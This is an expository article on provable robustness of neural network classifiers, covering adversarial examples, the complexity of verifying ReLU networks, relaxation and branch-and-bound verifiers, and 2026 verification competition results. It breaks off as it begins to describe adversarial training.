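# Guaranteed robustness in neural networks and what a description of their geometry could add

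## What robustness means and what counts as a guarantee

A neural network classifier is a program, fitted to labelled examples, that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as marking an email "spam" or "legitimate". The classifier is robust at an input if no small change to that input changes the class it assigns. Engineers usually test for robustness by searching for a small change that does. If they find none, a better search might still find one, whereas a proof would rule this out. Researchers working on guaranteed robustness study how much can be proved, and whether describing the regions into which a network divides its inputs would make it possible to prove more.

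An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that the network's answer changes. The usual illustration, repeated in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), is a picture that a network correctly labels "panda" and a second picture that looks identical to the human eye but gets a different label. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy produced this effect in GoogLeNet, an image classifier, by shifting the numbers that make up an ImageNet photograph by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image encoding.

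The phenomenon is older than deep learning. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces its study to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few changes to the text could get a spam email past a linear filter and leave the message readable. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), which dates from 2013, extended the idea to nonlinear classifiers, including neural networks. The attack starts from a malicious sample and lowers the classifier's score by gradient descent, returning the sample to a maximum distance from the original whenever a step takes it further. It easily evaded detectors of PDF malware.

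In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) independently found the same weakness in deep image networks and coined the term "adversarial examples". They made the network AlexNet give the label "ostrich" to photographs it had previously classified correctly, using changes that averaged about 0.0065 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. Their experiments on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, show why random testing is a poor guide to the worst case. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable but still left 51% of them correctly classified, whereas crafted changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 left none correctly classified.

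### Scores, distances and the decision boundary

A classifier computes a score for each class and reports the class with the highest score. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certified robustness, writes the scores as f₁(x), …, f_C(x) for C classes and the answer as the index i at which fᵢ(x) is largest. The margin is the difference between the highest score and the next highest. All the inputs that get the same label make up a decision region, and the decision boundary is the surface where the two highest scores are equal and the label changes.

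We need a measure of size to say that a change is small. An input is a list of n numbers, such as pixel values, and a change δ is a list of the same length. The two most common measures are the ℓ2 norm, which is straight-line length, ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²), and the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single number, ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|. The perturbation ball around x contains all inputs within distance ε of x under the chosen norm. When n = 2, it is a disc for ℓ2 and a square for ℓ∞. A value of ε is hard to interpret without knowing the norm. For example, an ℓ∞ limit of 0.1 on an MNIST digit, which has 784 pixels, allows every pixel to change by 0.1 at once, for an ℓ2 length of 2.8.

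The robust radius at x is the distance from x to the nearest point of the decision boundary. A certificate is a proved lower bound on that distance.

For a linear classifier, the radius follows from a short calculation. Suppose a classifier with two inputs has the score f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, with weights w = (3, 4) and constant b = −5. It outputs "yes" when the score is positive and "no" when it is negative, so the decision boundary is the line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 5. At x = (3, 4) the score is 9 + 16 − 5 = 20, so a change to the input must lower the score by 20 to reach the boundary.

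Under ℓ2, the score falls fastest in the direction of −w, by ‖w‖₂ = √(9 + 16) = 5 per unit of distance. The boundary is therefore 20/5 = 4 away, and the nearest point on it is (0.6, 0.8). Under ℓ∞, both coordinates can decrease by the full distance at once, so the score can fall by ‖w‖₁ = 3 + 4 = 7 per unit. The boundary is then 20/7, or about 2.86, away, and this change reaches it at (1/7, 8/7). *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives the general formulas for the distance: |f(x)|/‖w‖₂ for ℓ2 and |f(x)|/‖w‖₁ for ℓ∞.

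The second formula accounts for a good deal of fragility. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that if a linear classifier has n weights of average size m, an ℓ∞ change of ε can move its score by εmn. This change in score grows with the number of inputs, even though no input moves by more than ε. Their linear classifier for telling handwritten 3s from 7s misclassified 1.6% of the original images. When they moved every pixel by 0.25 in the worst direction, the error rate rose to 99%.

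Most work on verification concerns ReLU networks. Each unit in such a network takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant to get a number z, and outputs max(0, z). *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) calls a unit active when z is positive and passes through unchanged, and inactive when the output is 0. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) uses a toy network with two inputs between 0 and 1 and the output max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, x₁ − x₂). Where x₁ exceeds x₂, both units are active and the output is 2x₁. Where x₂ exceeds x₁, the second unit is inactive and the output is x₁ + x₂. Larger networks divide their inputs into many more regions, each a polytope on which the output is linear, so the decision boundary is flat within each polytope and can bend where two polytopes meet.

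Robustness at an input is thus a geometric quantity, the distance from that input to a surface. Anyone who knew exactly where the surface lay could, in principle, calculate the robust radius at every input.

No simple formula gives that distance for a deep network, so researchers bound it from above and below. An attack that succeeds at distance d shows that the robust radius is at most d, and a certificate of size c shows that it is at least c. The attack in *DeepFool* replaces the network with its linear approximation at the current point, moves to the boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the label changes. On GoogLeNet, the changes it found averaged 0.19% of the image's Euclidean norm. *DeepFool* also tests the older fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step, using the smallest step size that changed the labels of 90% of the images. Those changes averaged 4.7%.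 The weaker attack alone would have given an estimate of robustness about 25 times as large. Even the smaller figure is an upper bound, because the *DeepFool* attack is not guaranteed to find the closest point on the boundary.

### Robust accuracy and its two bounds

Distances at single inputs lead to a score for the whole classifier. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, define robust accuracy at radius ε as the probability that an input drawn from the data is both correctly classified and robust at that radius. At ε = 0 this is ordinary accuracy. Nobody can compute it by trying every neighbour: a single MNIST image has more than 10²⁰⁰ of them, as Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, note. Two computable quantities bracket it. Attack-tested accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that survive a given set of attacks. Certified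 accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and that someone has proved robust at the stated radius. On any one test set, with the norm and ε fixed,

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ attack-tested accuracy.

Suppose that a network classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly. Attacks cause errors on 400 of those, leaving an attack-tested accuracy of 50%. A proof method establishes robustness for 300, giving a certified accuracy of 30%. The true robust accuracy lies between these two bounds, because the remaining 200 images may be vulnerable despite surviving the attacks, or robust even though the method could not prove it. Mu and Lim report that the gap between the bounds is often substantial in practice and that few models make real progress on both at once. They also warn against ranking models by attack-tested accuracy, since the result depends on the attack, and a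 model trained against one attack may look more robust under that attack than it is.

A verifier is a program that attempts such proofs. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) gives it three possible outputs: robustness proved, counterexample found, or inconclusive. A verifier is sound if it never reports a fragile input as robust, and complete if it settles every case given enough time. Certified accuracy is a true lower bound on robust accuracy only if the verifier is sound. Completeness affects how close that bound can get to the true value.

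Li and colleagues state the verifier's task as minimising the true class's score minus a rival's score over all inputs in the perturbation ball. If that minimum is positive for every rival, no input in the ball gets a different label. A method that computes the minimum exactly is complete. A method that computes only a lower bound is still sound and usually takes much less computation, but when the bound is not positive, the network may still be robust on the ball because the bound may be loose. Attacks can prove that a network is not robust, since every counterexample they find is real, but failing to find one does not prove robustness. An attack that always found an adversarial example when one existed would be a complete verifier.

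### Four kinds of guarantee

In the literature, "guarantee" refers to statements that differ widely in scope. The most common guarantee, called local robustness, is that the predicted label stays the same throughout the ball of radius ε around one input x. This does not carry over to other inputs, so a deployed system that relies on it has to compute a new certificate for each input.

A guarantee for a share of a test set is a count of local results. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) explains that researchers would ideally check every ball that matters in use, but no formal description of those balls exists, so they check the balls around the inputs of a test set instead. A certified accuracy of 60% means that 60% of the test inputs have a proven local guarantee. It is only an estimate of how likely a new input is to have one, and the estimate is sound only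 if the new input comes from the same source as the test set.

Guarantees for all inputs in a domain are stronger. Katz and colleagues proved several for 45 small networks, each with 300 ReLU units, from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. One is that the advisory will always be "clear-of-conflict" if the intruding aircraft is sufficiently far away. This fixes the output for a whole range of sensor readings and involves no reference input.

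A classifier that uses at least two labels cannot be robust at every input in its domain. Along a straight path between two inputs with different labels, the label must change somewhere, and there are inputs arbitrarily close together on either side of the change. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) allows for this in local checks by letting the radius vary. The radius should be large for an input deep inside a region, but even a tiny one may be acceptable near a boundary. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) avoids the problem by letting the classifier abstain. If the classifier answers only when no boundary lies within ε/2 of the input, a straight line between two inputs with different answers must cross a boundary more than ε/2 from each of them, so they are more than ε apart. Any two inputs within ε of each other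 therefore get the same label, unless the classifier abstains on at least one of them. A classifier that always abstained would also satisfy this definition, so the property is useful only alongside good accuracy.

*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) states global robustness over a rectangular box of inputs, with a lower and an upper limit for each coordinate. Athavale and colleagues instead use confidence, requiring two nearby inputs to get the same label whenever the network's confidence is high for both. Global properties compare two runs of the network with both inputs free to vary, which makes them much harder to check than local ones. Verifiers of local robustness handle networks with thousands of units. The method of Athavale and colleagues handles up to 500 ReLU units in a layer, or six layers of 50, while the previous best handled 15 units in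 total.

Probability can enter a guarantee through the proof procedure or through the claim itself. Li and colleagues call a verifier probabilistic if it refuses to certify a fragile input with a stated probability, such as 99.9%. The certified claim is still that the ball contains no adversarial example, and the remaining 0.1% is the chance that the verifier certifies a fragile input by mistake. Probabilistic robustness, as Mu and Lim define it, is a weaker claim. It requires only that wrong answers fill no more than a small fraction κ of the ball, so a network can meet the requirement at an input and still have adversarial examples there. Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an input rarely hits, and a limit on the fraction of wrong answers allows such pockets. This limit may suit random sensor noise, but it is a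 poor substitute for a certificate against an adversary who searches for wrong answers.

### Stable, correct, robust, certifiable

A certificate proves only that a network's answer is stable, so the answer can still be wrong. If a network labels a stop sign "speed limit", a certificate at that image proves that it gives the same wrong label to every image in the ball. A classifier that answers "cat" to everything has an infinite robust radius at every input. Brau and colleagues observe that to certify correctness, the system would need access to the true label at the moment of use, and no current method comes close to that. Certified accuracy does take correctness into account, since it counts only inputs that the network labels correctly. This requires known labels, so it can be done on a test set but not for a new input in the field.

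Robustness and certifiability are also separate properties. The linear classifier for 3s and 7s is perfectly certifiable, because the formula |f(x)|/‖w‖₁ gives its exact ℓ∞ radius at any image, but it is extremely fragile, with radii below 0.25 for nearly every digit. Conversely, heavy data augmentation can make a network hard to fool even though nobody has a workable way to prove its robustness. Li and colleagues describe something close to this among small networks trained to resist attacks. Complete verifiers can show that these networks are highly robust, while most incomplete verifiers cannot do so for the same kind of network. A low certified accuracy may therefore reflect either a fragile network or a loose method of proof.

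## Verifying a trained network by exact search and by relaxed bounds

To certify an input, a verifier must prove that the true class's score minus each rival's stays positive over the whole perturbation ball. Because subtraction is linear, the verifier can merge it into the last layer. For each rival, it then has to show that the minimum of a single-output network over the ball is above zero. A proof method's looseness and running time depend mostly on how it treats the ReLU units.

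Without the ReLUs, every unit would pass on its weighted sum unchanged, and the whole network would be one linear function. Checking it would then reduce to linear programming, as *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) points out. A linear program optimises a linear function under linear constraints, and computers can solve one in polynomial time.

### Why exact verification is hard

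Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Their theorem concerns the search for a counterexample, which means deciding whether any input to a given network meets a set of linear conditions on the network's inputs and outputs. Running the network on a proposed input quickly shows whether it meets the conditions, so the problem is in the class NP. To show that it is as hard as any problem in NP, they translated 3-SAT into it. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each joining three variables or their negations with "or", such as "a or not-b or c". The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false makes every clause true. No known method does this in polynomial time for all formulas, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

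The translation turns each variable into a network input, with 1 for true and 0 for false, so the negation of x is 1 − x. If s is the sum of a clause's three values, the network computes 1 − ReLU(1 − s). This is 0 when all three are false and 1 when at least one is true. The ReLU keeps the result at 1 when two or three are true. With n clauses, the results add up to n exactly when the assignment satisfies the formula.

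The translation fails for inputs such as 0.5, so the network also computes x − ReLU(2x − 1) for each input x. This expression equals x when x is between 0 and 1/2, and 1 − x when x is between 1/2 and 1. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) notes that, for x between 0 and 1, the expression is 0 only when x is 0 or 1. A verifier that could quickly tell whether the clause total can reach n while all these terms are 0 would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

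Proving robustness means showing that no counterexample exists, and the complexity class for such problems is coNP. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) proves that several versions of ℓ∞ robustness are coNP-complete for ReLU networks. According to *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024), verification is coNP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

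The number of inputs matters more. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) consider a network with d inputs, ℓ layers (ℓ − 1 of them hidden) and at most n units per hidden layer. A program can check any linear property of this network by going through its linear regions one at a time, in a number of steps that grows roughly as n^((ℓ−1)d). With one hidden layer of 100 units, that is 10,000 for two inputs and 10¹⁵⁶⁸ for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit.

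Froese and colleagues show that this crude method is essentially the best possible, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that solving 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. Verification takes polynomial time for a small, fixed number of inputs and layers, but the number of inputs appears in the exponent. They also prove that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single input if the number of layers is unlimited.

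Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, strengthen this last result by showing that four units per layer are enough. Their network reads a whole assignment of true and false from the digits of one number between 0 and 1. In base 4, the digit 1 stands for true and the digit 3 for false, so "true, false, true" becomes 1/4 + 3/16 + 1/64 = 29/64. Ordinary binary digits would not work, because a network's output changes continuously with its input and so cannot jump from 0 to 1 as the input passes one half. The digits 1 and 3 leave gaps between valid codes where the output can change gradually. With one unit per layer, the problem can be solved in polynomial time, and its complexity for two and three units is still open.

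Hard instances need not depend on exact coincidences among the weights, which the randomness of training would destroy. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, shows this in a model where an adversary picks a network and Gaussian noise then shifts every weight and bias independently. Even with noise of standard deviation 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005), no sound and complete verifier has a polynomial expected running time for every starting network, unless randomised algorithms can solve all NP problems in polynomial time. The proof translates a formula with m clauses into a network whose maximum output is m/60 above a threshold if the formula is satisfiable, and at least m/60 below it if every assignment violates a tenth of the clauses. This gap grows with m, and the noise overcomes it with probability at most e^(−m/8).

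All these theorems concern worst-case networks, and Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify. Even translated 3-SAT formulas can be manageable at moderate size. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a benchmark of 100 random formulas with up to 100 variables, half of them satisfiable, turned into ReLU networks by this kind of construction. Four of the competing tools solved all 100.

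### Intervals, triangles and backward bounds

Most verifiers compute a bound before attempting an exact answer. A relaxation replaces the network with an easier problem whose solutions include every output the network can produce, so any bound on those solutions also holds for the network.

The network f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) computes the absolute value of x, so its true maximum for x between −1 and 1 is 1. Interval arithmetic, the simplest relaxation, computes a lower and an upper limit for each unit, layer by layer. It calculates the upper limit of a weighted sum by combining positive weights with upper limits and negative weights with lower limits, and does the reverse for the lower limit. A ReLU then turns any negative limit into 0. In this network, x and −x both range over [−1, 1], so each ReLU outputs something in [0, 1] and the sum has an upper bound of 2. This is twice the true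 maximum because the intervals do not capture that both units depend on the same x. The units cannot both output 1 at once, since one does so only at x = 1 and the other only at x = −1.

Suppose a classifier's margin is 1.5 − f(x). Its true minimum is 0.5, so the classifier is robust on this interval. Interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, which does not determine whether the classifier is robust.

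A unit loses precision in this way only if the verifier cannot tell whether it is active. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, call a unit stable if the interval [l, u] for its weighted sum z does not cross 0. Such a unit is always active or always inactive over the ball, so it is linear there. If l is negative and u is positive, the unit is unstable, and a sound verifier must allow for both cases. The resulting errors build up from layer to layer.

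The triangle relaxation describes an unstable unit more closely by keeping the link between its weighted sum z and its output h. The true graph of the ReLU on [l, u] is a bent line, flat up to 0 and rising with slope 1 after it. The relaxation allows every point in the triangle that the bent line forms with the straight segment joining its two ends:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, and h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

No smaller convex region contains the whole bent line. In the example, l = −1 and u = 1 for both units, so the upper limits are (x + 1)/2 for the first and (1 − x)/2 for the second. These limits sum to 1 at every x, so the relaxation gives the exact maximum. The lower bound on the margin becomes 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, which proves robustness.

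With a triangle for every unstable unit, the whole network becomes a linear program, but solving one for every rival label and every input is slow on large networks. CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues published in 2018, avoids the linear program by using just one upper and one lower line per unit. It works backwards from the output:

1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the units in the last hidden layer.
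2. To get an upper bound, replace each unit that has a positive weight by its upper line, and each unit that has a negative weight by its lower line. The result is a linear function of that layer's weighted sums, and hence of the layer before.
3. Repeat until only the network's inputs remain.
4. Maximise the resulting linear function over the ball, which takes one short formula, as for the linear classifier with f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5.

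In the example, step 2 replaces f(x) by (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2. The two terms in x cancel, and the bound is again 1. Interval bounds lose this cancellation because they reduce each unit to a pair of numbers before adding. In a deeper network, the verifier first needs l and u for every hidden unit, which it can compute by running the same backward pass from that unit.

The lower line can have any slope α between 0 and 1, since the bound h ≥ αz holds for all of them, and the best slope depends on the rest of the network. For a lower bound on f(x) in the example, slopes α₁ and α₂ give (α₁ − α₂)x, whose minimum over [−1, 1] is −|α₁ − α₂|. Equal slopes give the exact minimum of 0, while slopes of 1 and 0 give −1. The variant α-CROWN optimizes these slopes by gradient ascent. Every setting it tries gives a sound bound, so the optimization can stop at any time.

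### Where relaxations stop

The triangle relaxation does not always give an exact bound. The toy network of Athavale and colleagues, with inputs between 0 and 1 and the output ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), has a true maximum of 2. The first unit is stable, since x₁ + x₂ is never negative. The second is unstable, since x₁ − x₂ ranges from −1 to 1. Interval bounds give a maximum of 2 + 1 = 3. The triangle limits the second unit's output to at most (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2. Adding x₁ + x₂ gives a maximum of 2.5 at x₁ = x₂ = 1, where the triangle allows the second unit to output 0.5 although its true output is 0.

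*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) examined how much of the gap between proofs and attacks comes from shortcuts such as CROWN's single lines, and how much comes from the triangle itself. It placed the existing methods in one framework, in which the full linear program with triangles gives the tightest bounds for ReLU networks. The team then spent more than 22 CPU-years solving that program exactly for networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, but the exact solutions did not significantly narrow the gap. The loss therefore comes mainly from relaxing each unit separately, a limit researchers now call the convex relaxation barrier.

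Later theorems show that retraining or redesigning the network cannot always avoid such losses. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, proved that for any network that classifies just three points, there is a true specification over those points that interval analysis cannot prove. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2024) extended this kind of analysis to the triangle in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*. They showed that triangles allow exact analysis of more functions than intervals do when there is one input. But with two or more inputs, there are convex, piecewise linear functions that never decrease in any input and that no ReLU network can represent with exact triangle bounds.

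A multi-neuron relaxation describes several units together, so it can exclude combinations of outputs that never occur. In the toy network, the sum of the two outputs never exceeds 2, and a relaxation that includes this fact gives the exact answer. However, Mao and colleagues (2026) proved that even the best joint description of any fixed number of units and layers is loose for some networks. They also found that the bounds can be made exact by either dividing the inputs into convex pieces or adding a moderate number of specially designed ReLU units that leave the network's function unchanged.

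Relusplitter, a program by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, is a counterpart to the second remedy that makes verification harder. It rewrites a network so that it has more unstable units but still computes exactly the same function. Two networks with identical decision regions can therefore differ in how hard they are to verify. At least part of the difficulty comes from how a network computes its function, and no one could predict that part from the shape of the decision boundary alone.

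### Splitting the problem

An unstable unit no longer loosens the bound once its phase, active or inactive, is fixed. Splitting fixes the phase by treating the two cases as separate problems. For f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), splitting at 0 leaves f(x) = x on the right half and f(x) = −x on the left, and both have a maximum of 1, the exact answer. In the toy network, splitting on the second unit leaves 2x₁ where it is active and x₁ + x₂ where it is inactive, and both are at most 2.

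A network with 30 unstable units has up to 2³⁰, or about a billion, combinations of phases, so practical methods try to split into cases as little as possible. Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues built, first ignores the ReLUs. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that it uses the Simplex method for linear programs to find values that satisfy all the linear constraints, and then checks whether they also satisfy the ReLU constraints. If some unit's output does not match its input, Reluplex changes one of the values, which may break a linear constraint that it then has to repair. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) explains that when Reluplex splits, it creates two new problems, one for each phase of a single ReLU. If the search finds values that satisfy every constraint, they form a counterexample, and if every branch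 is impossible, the property holds.

Mixed-integer programming is another exact method. It records each unstable unit's phase in a variable that must be 0 or 1, then uses a general optimisation program to do the search. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2025) surveys uses of this idea for training, checking and shrinking networks.

Today's leading verifiers combine splitting with the fast bounds of CROWN, in a scheme called branch and bound. The best known is α,β-CROWN, developed by a team led by Xiangru Zhong and Huan Zhang at the University of Illinois. For each rival label, the search goes as follows:

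1. Compute a lower bound on the margin over the whole ball, adjusting the slopes α to raise it.
2. If the bound is positive, the ball contains no input that gets the rival label.
3. Otherwise, choose an unstable unit and create two subproblems, one with the unit active and one with it inactive.
4. Compute a new bound for each. Discard the subproblems whose bound is positive, and split the rest again.

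If the search finds a concrete input with a negative margin, the network is not robust and the search ends. If every subproblem has a positive bound, the network is robust on the ball. A subproblem with no unstable units left is a linear program, so the search always finishes given enough time.

Bound propagation works on boxes, but a split adds a constraint that is not a box, such as x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0. To use this constraint, the tool multiplies x₁ − x₂ by a number β ≥ 0, the β in its name. It adds the result to the linear function it is bounding for a lower bound, or subtracts it for an upper bound. This keeps the bound valid and may make it tighter. For example, consider an upper bound on x₁ − x₂/2 in the half where x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0, with both inputs between 0 and 1. Over the full box, the maximum is 1. Subtracting half of x₁ − x₂, which is never positive in this half, leaves x₁/2, which gives an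 upper bound of 0.5, the exact maximum in this half. The tool finds good values for all the multipliers by the same gradient ascent it uses for the slopes, and it processes many subproblems at once on a graphics card.

According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN also adds cutting planes, extra inequalities that every real run of the network satisfies but some false solutions of the relaxation do not. In the toy network, the second unit's output is at most 1 − x₂ because x₁ is at most 1. Adding that inequality to the triangle gives (x₁ + x₂) + (1 − x₂) = 1 + x₁ ≤ 2, so the bound is exact without a split. The tool's BICCOS component derives such inequalities from the branch-and-bound search. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN can pass its bounds to a mixed-integer solver.

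### What verifiers could settle in 2026

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verification tools every year since 2020. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. In 2026 the main track had 24 benchmarks with 467 networks and 3,373 instances, and an extended track added 245 instances. The entrants chose the main track's benchmarks by vote.

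Each team picked one of three equally priced types of Amazon cloud machine. Both leading tools ran on one with 32 virtual processor cores and an A10G graphics card with 24 GB of memory. Time limits varied by benchmark, for example 20 seconds for a sentence classifier, 100 seconds for CIFAR-100 image networks and 116 seconds for collision-avoidance networks. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earned 10 points, an incorrect result lost 150, and a timeout earned 0. The organisers then rescaled each benchmark so that its best tool scored 100.

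α,β-CROWN came first with 2,344.0 points out of a possible 2,400. It solved 3,164 instances, or 94%: 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 2,278.6 points and 3,108 instances, followed by PyRAT with 1,813.6 points and NeuralSAT with 1,725.5. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created Vibecheck in two months with the coding agent Claude Code. It uses much the same ingredients as α,β-CROWN, including adjustable slopes and branch and bound on a graphics card.

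The overall share of 94% owes a good deal to one easy benchmark. The sentence classifier, safeNLP, accounts for 1,080 of the 3,373 instances, and both leading tools solved all of them. On the other 23 benchmarks together, α,β-CROWN solved 91%. The results vary widely with the type of network:

| Benchmark | Network | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
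| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | fully connected | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 | 186 |
| safeNLP (sentences) | fully connected | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 | 1,080 |
| TLL Verify Bench (synthetic) | two-level lattice | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 | 32 |
| cGAN (image generation) | convolutional or transformer | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 | 20 |
| MalBeWare (malware) | fully connected or convolutional | 102,000 to 1.5 million | about 4,000 | 150 of 150 | 148 |
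| CORA (small images) | fully connected | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 152 of 180 | 152 |
| TinyImageNet | residual | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 | 178 |
| CIFAR-100 | residual | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 | 158 |
| ViT (small images) | vision transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 | 111 |
| VGGNet-16 (ImageNet photographs) | convolutional | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 of 18 | 16 |

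The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. When only two or five inputs could vary, the leading tools settled nearly every question about networks with up to 68 million parameters. This fits the result of Froese and colleagues that the number of inputs drives the amount of computation needed. The vision transformers had the lowest share of solved instances, although they are among the smallest networks in the table and the perturbation was small, at most 1/255 per pixel. They have two or three layers, with three attention heads in each, and classify only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Attention multiplies and normalises values that all depend on the input, and linear bounds on these operations are looser than those on a ReLU. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances. This is weak evidence that these networks are settled,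 because the benchmark's designers warn that it may not expose unsound verdicts, and ACT received penalties on ten instances elsewhere.

The designers of the CIFAR-100 benchmark removed every image that plain CROWN could verify, and they filtered the TinyImageNet images similarly, so the shares in the table understate how many ordinary test images a verifier could handle. Other benchmarks include very easy instances. In some of the 18 VGGNet-16 instances, for example, only one pixel can change, and a few proofs of that kind are little evidence of a network's certified accuracy on ImageNet.

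SuperSimple, a baseline that Konstantin Kaulen entered in the competition, gives an idea of what splitting contributes. It runs an attack and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, without splitting. It proved 544 instances, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN. On the malware classifiers it proved 120 of the 121 properties that α,β-CROWN proved, but on the collision-avoidance networks it proved only 54 of 139. SuperSimple ran without a graphics card, so some of the difference is due to hardware. However, the collision-avoidance networks have only 300 ReLU units each, and α-CROWN runs on them easily. The relaxation alone is too loose for many of their properties, which cover wide ranges of sensor readings.

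As of 2026, exact verification is routine for fully connected ReLU networks with a few hundred units and up to a few dozen inputs. For convolutional and residual image classifiers with a few million parameters, the leading tools solve most instances at small radii but regularly leave 10% to 20% unsolved. They left more unsolved on a benchmark of classifiers from recent certified training, where α,β-CROWN solved 38 of 60 instances that Kaulen had selected partly for their difficulty. The tools can analyze small vision transformers in most cases but are far from solving all the instances. The competition included no large language models and no image transformers of the size in commercial use, so its results are not evidence that anyone can verify such systems.

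### Reusing proofs

Certifying many inputs would take less computation if a verifier could reuse part of one proof in the next. Das and colleagues studied a technique that tries to do this with templates. A template is a box at layer k, and the verifier has already proved that every set of values inside it leads to the right label. For a later query, the verifier computes the possible values only as far as layer k. If they all lie inside the template, the earlier proof covers the remaining layers and the verifier can stop.

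The possible speedup is modest. In a seven-layer network with a template after the third layer, a matching query skips the last four layers. Even if every query matched and checking for a match took no time, verification would be at most 7/3 times as fast. A template at an earlier layer would let each matching query skip more layers, but Das and colleagues found that few queries match there. Templates at later layers match more queries but leave fewer layers to skip.

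Unstable units explain much of this. If a template covers a query, every unit unstable for the query is also unstable for the template, since the template's interval for that unit is at least as wide. A template that covers many queries therefore has all of their unstable units. If different queries make different units unstable, the template soon has so many that the bounds computed from it become too loose to prove anything. Das and colleagues measured the share of units that stay stable across a set of queries, and in nearly all cases a higher share went with more matches.

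Their main experiments used small networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, with ten images per network and 75,000 queries per image, each allowing a different set of pixels to change. All the queries for a template concerned the same image, which ought to favour reuse. When enough queries matched, the existing method of reuse made verification between 1.01 and 1.91 times as fast. When few or none matched, it made verification up to 14% slower, because the verifier spent time on comparisons that failed. On CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary training, no queries matched.

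Das and colleagues then built FastCert, which tries templates on a sample of 200 queries per image and uses them only at layers where they are likely to save time. It was on average 1.13 times as fast as the existing method. Part of that gain came from not using templates where they would have slowed verification.

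## Why proved robustness trails tested robustness

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) presents a CIFAR-10 classifier that still labels 73.71% of the test images correctly after a standard set of attacks, which may change every pixel value by up to 8/255. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) compares methods that come with proofs, and the best of them reaches 40.39% certified accuracy at the same radius. The two figures belong to different networks, and much of the 33-point gap comes from how networks are trained, so it doesn't measure only how loose today's proofs are. Training a network to be hard to attack differs from training it to be easy to verify, and no known method does both equally well.

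### Training against an attack

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights θ to lower its average loss, a number L(f(x), y) that is large when the network gives the true class y a low score. Adversarial training lowers the worst loss in the perturbation ball instead:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ), y) ].

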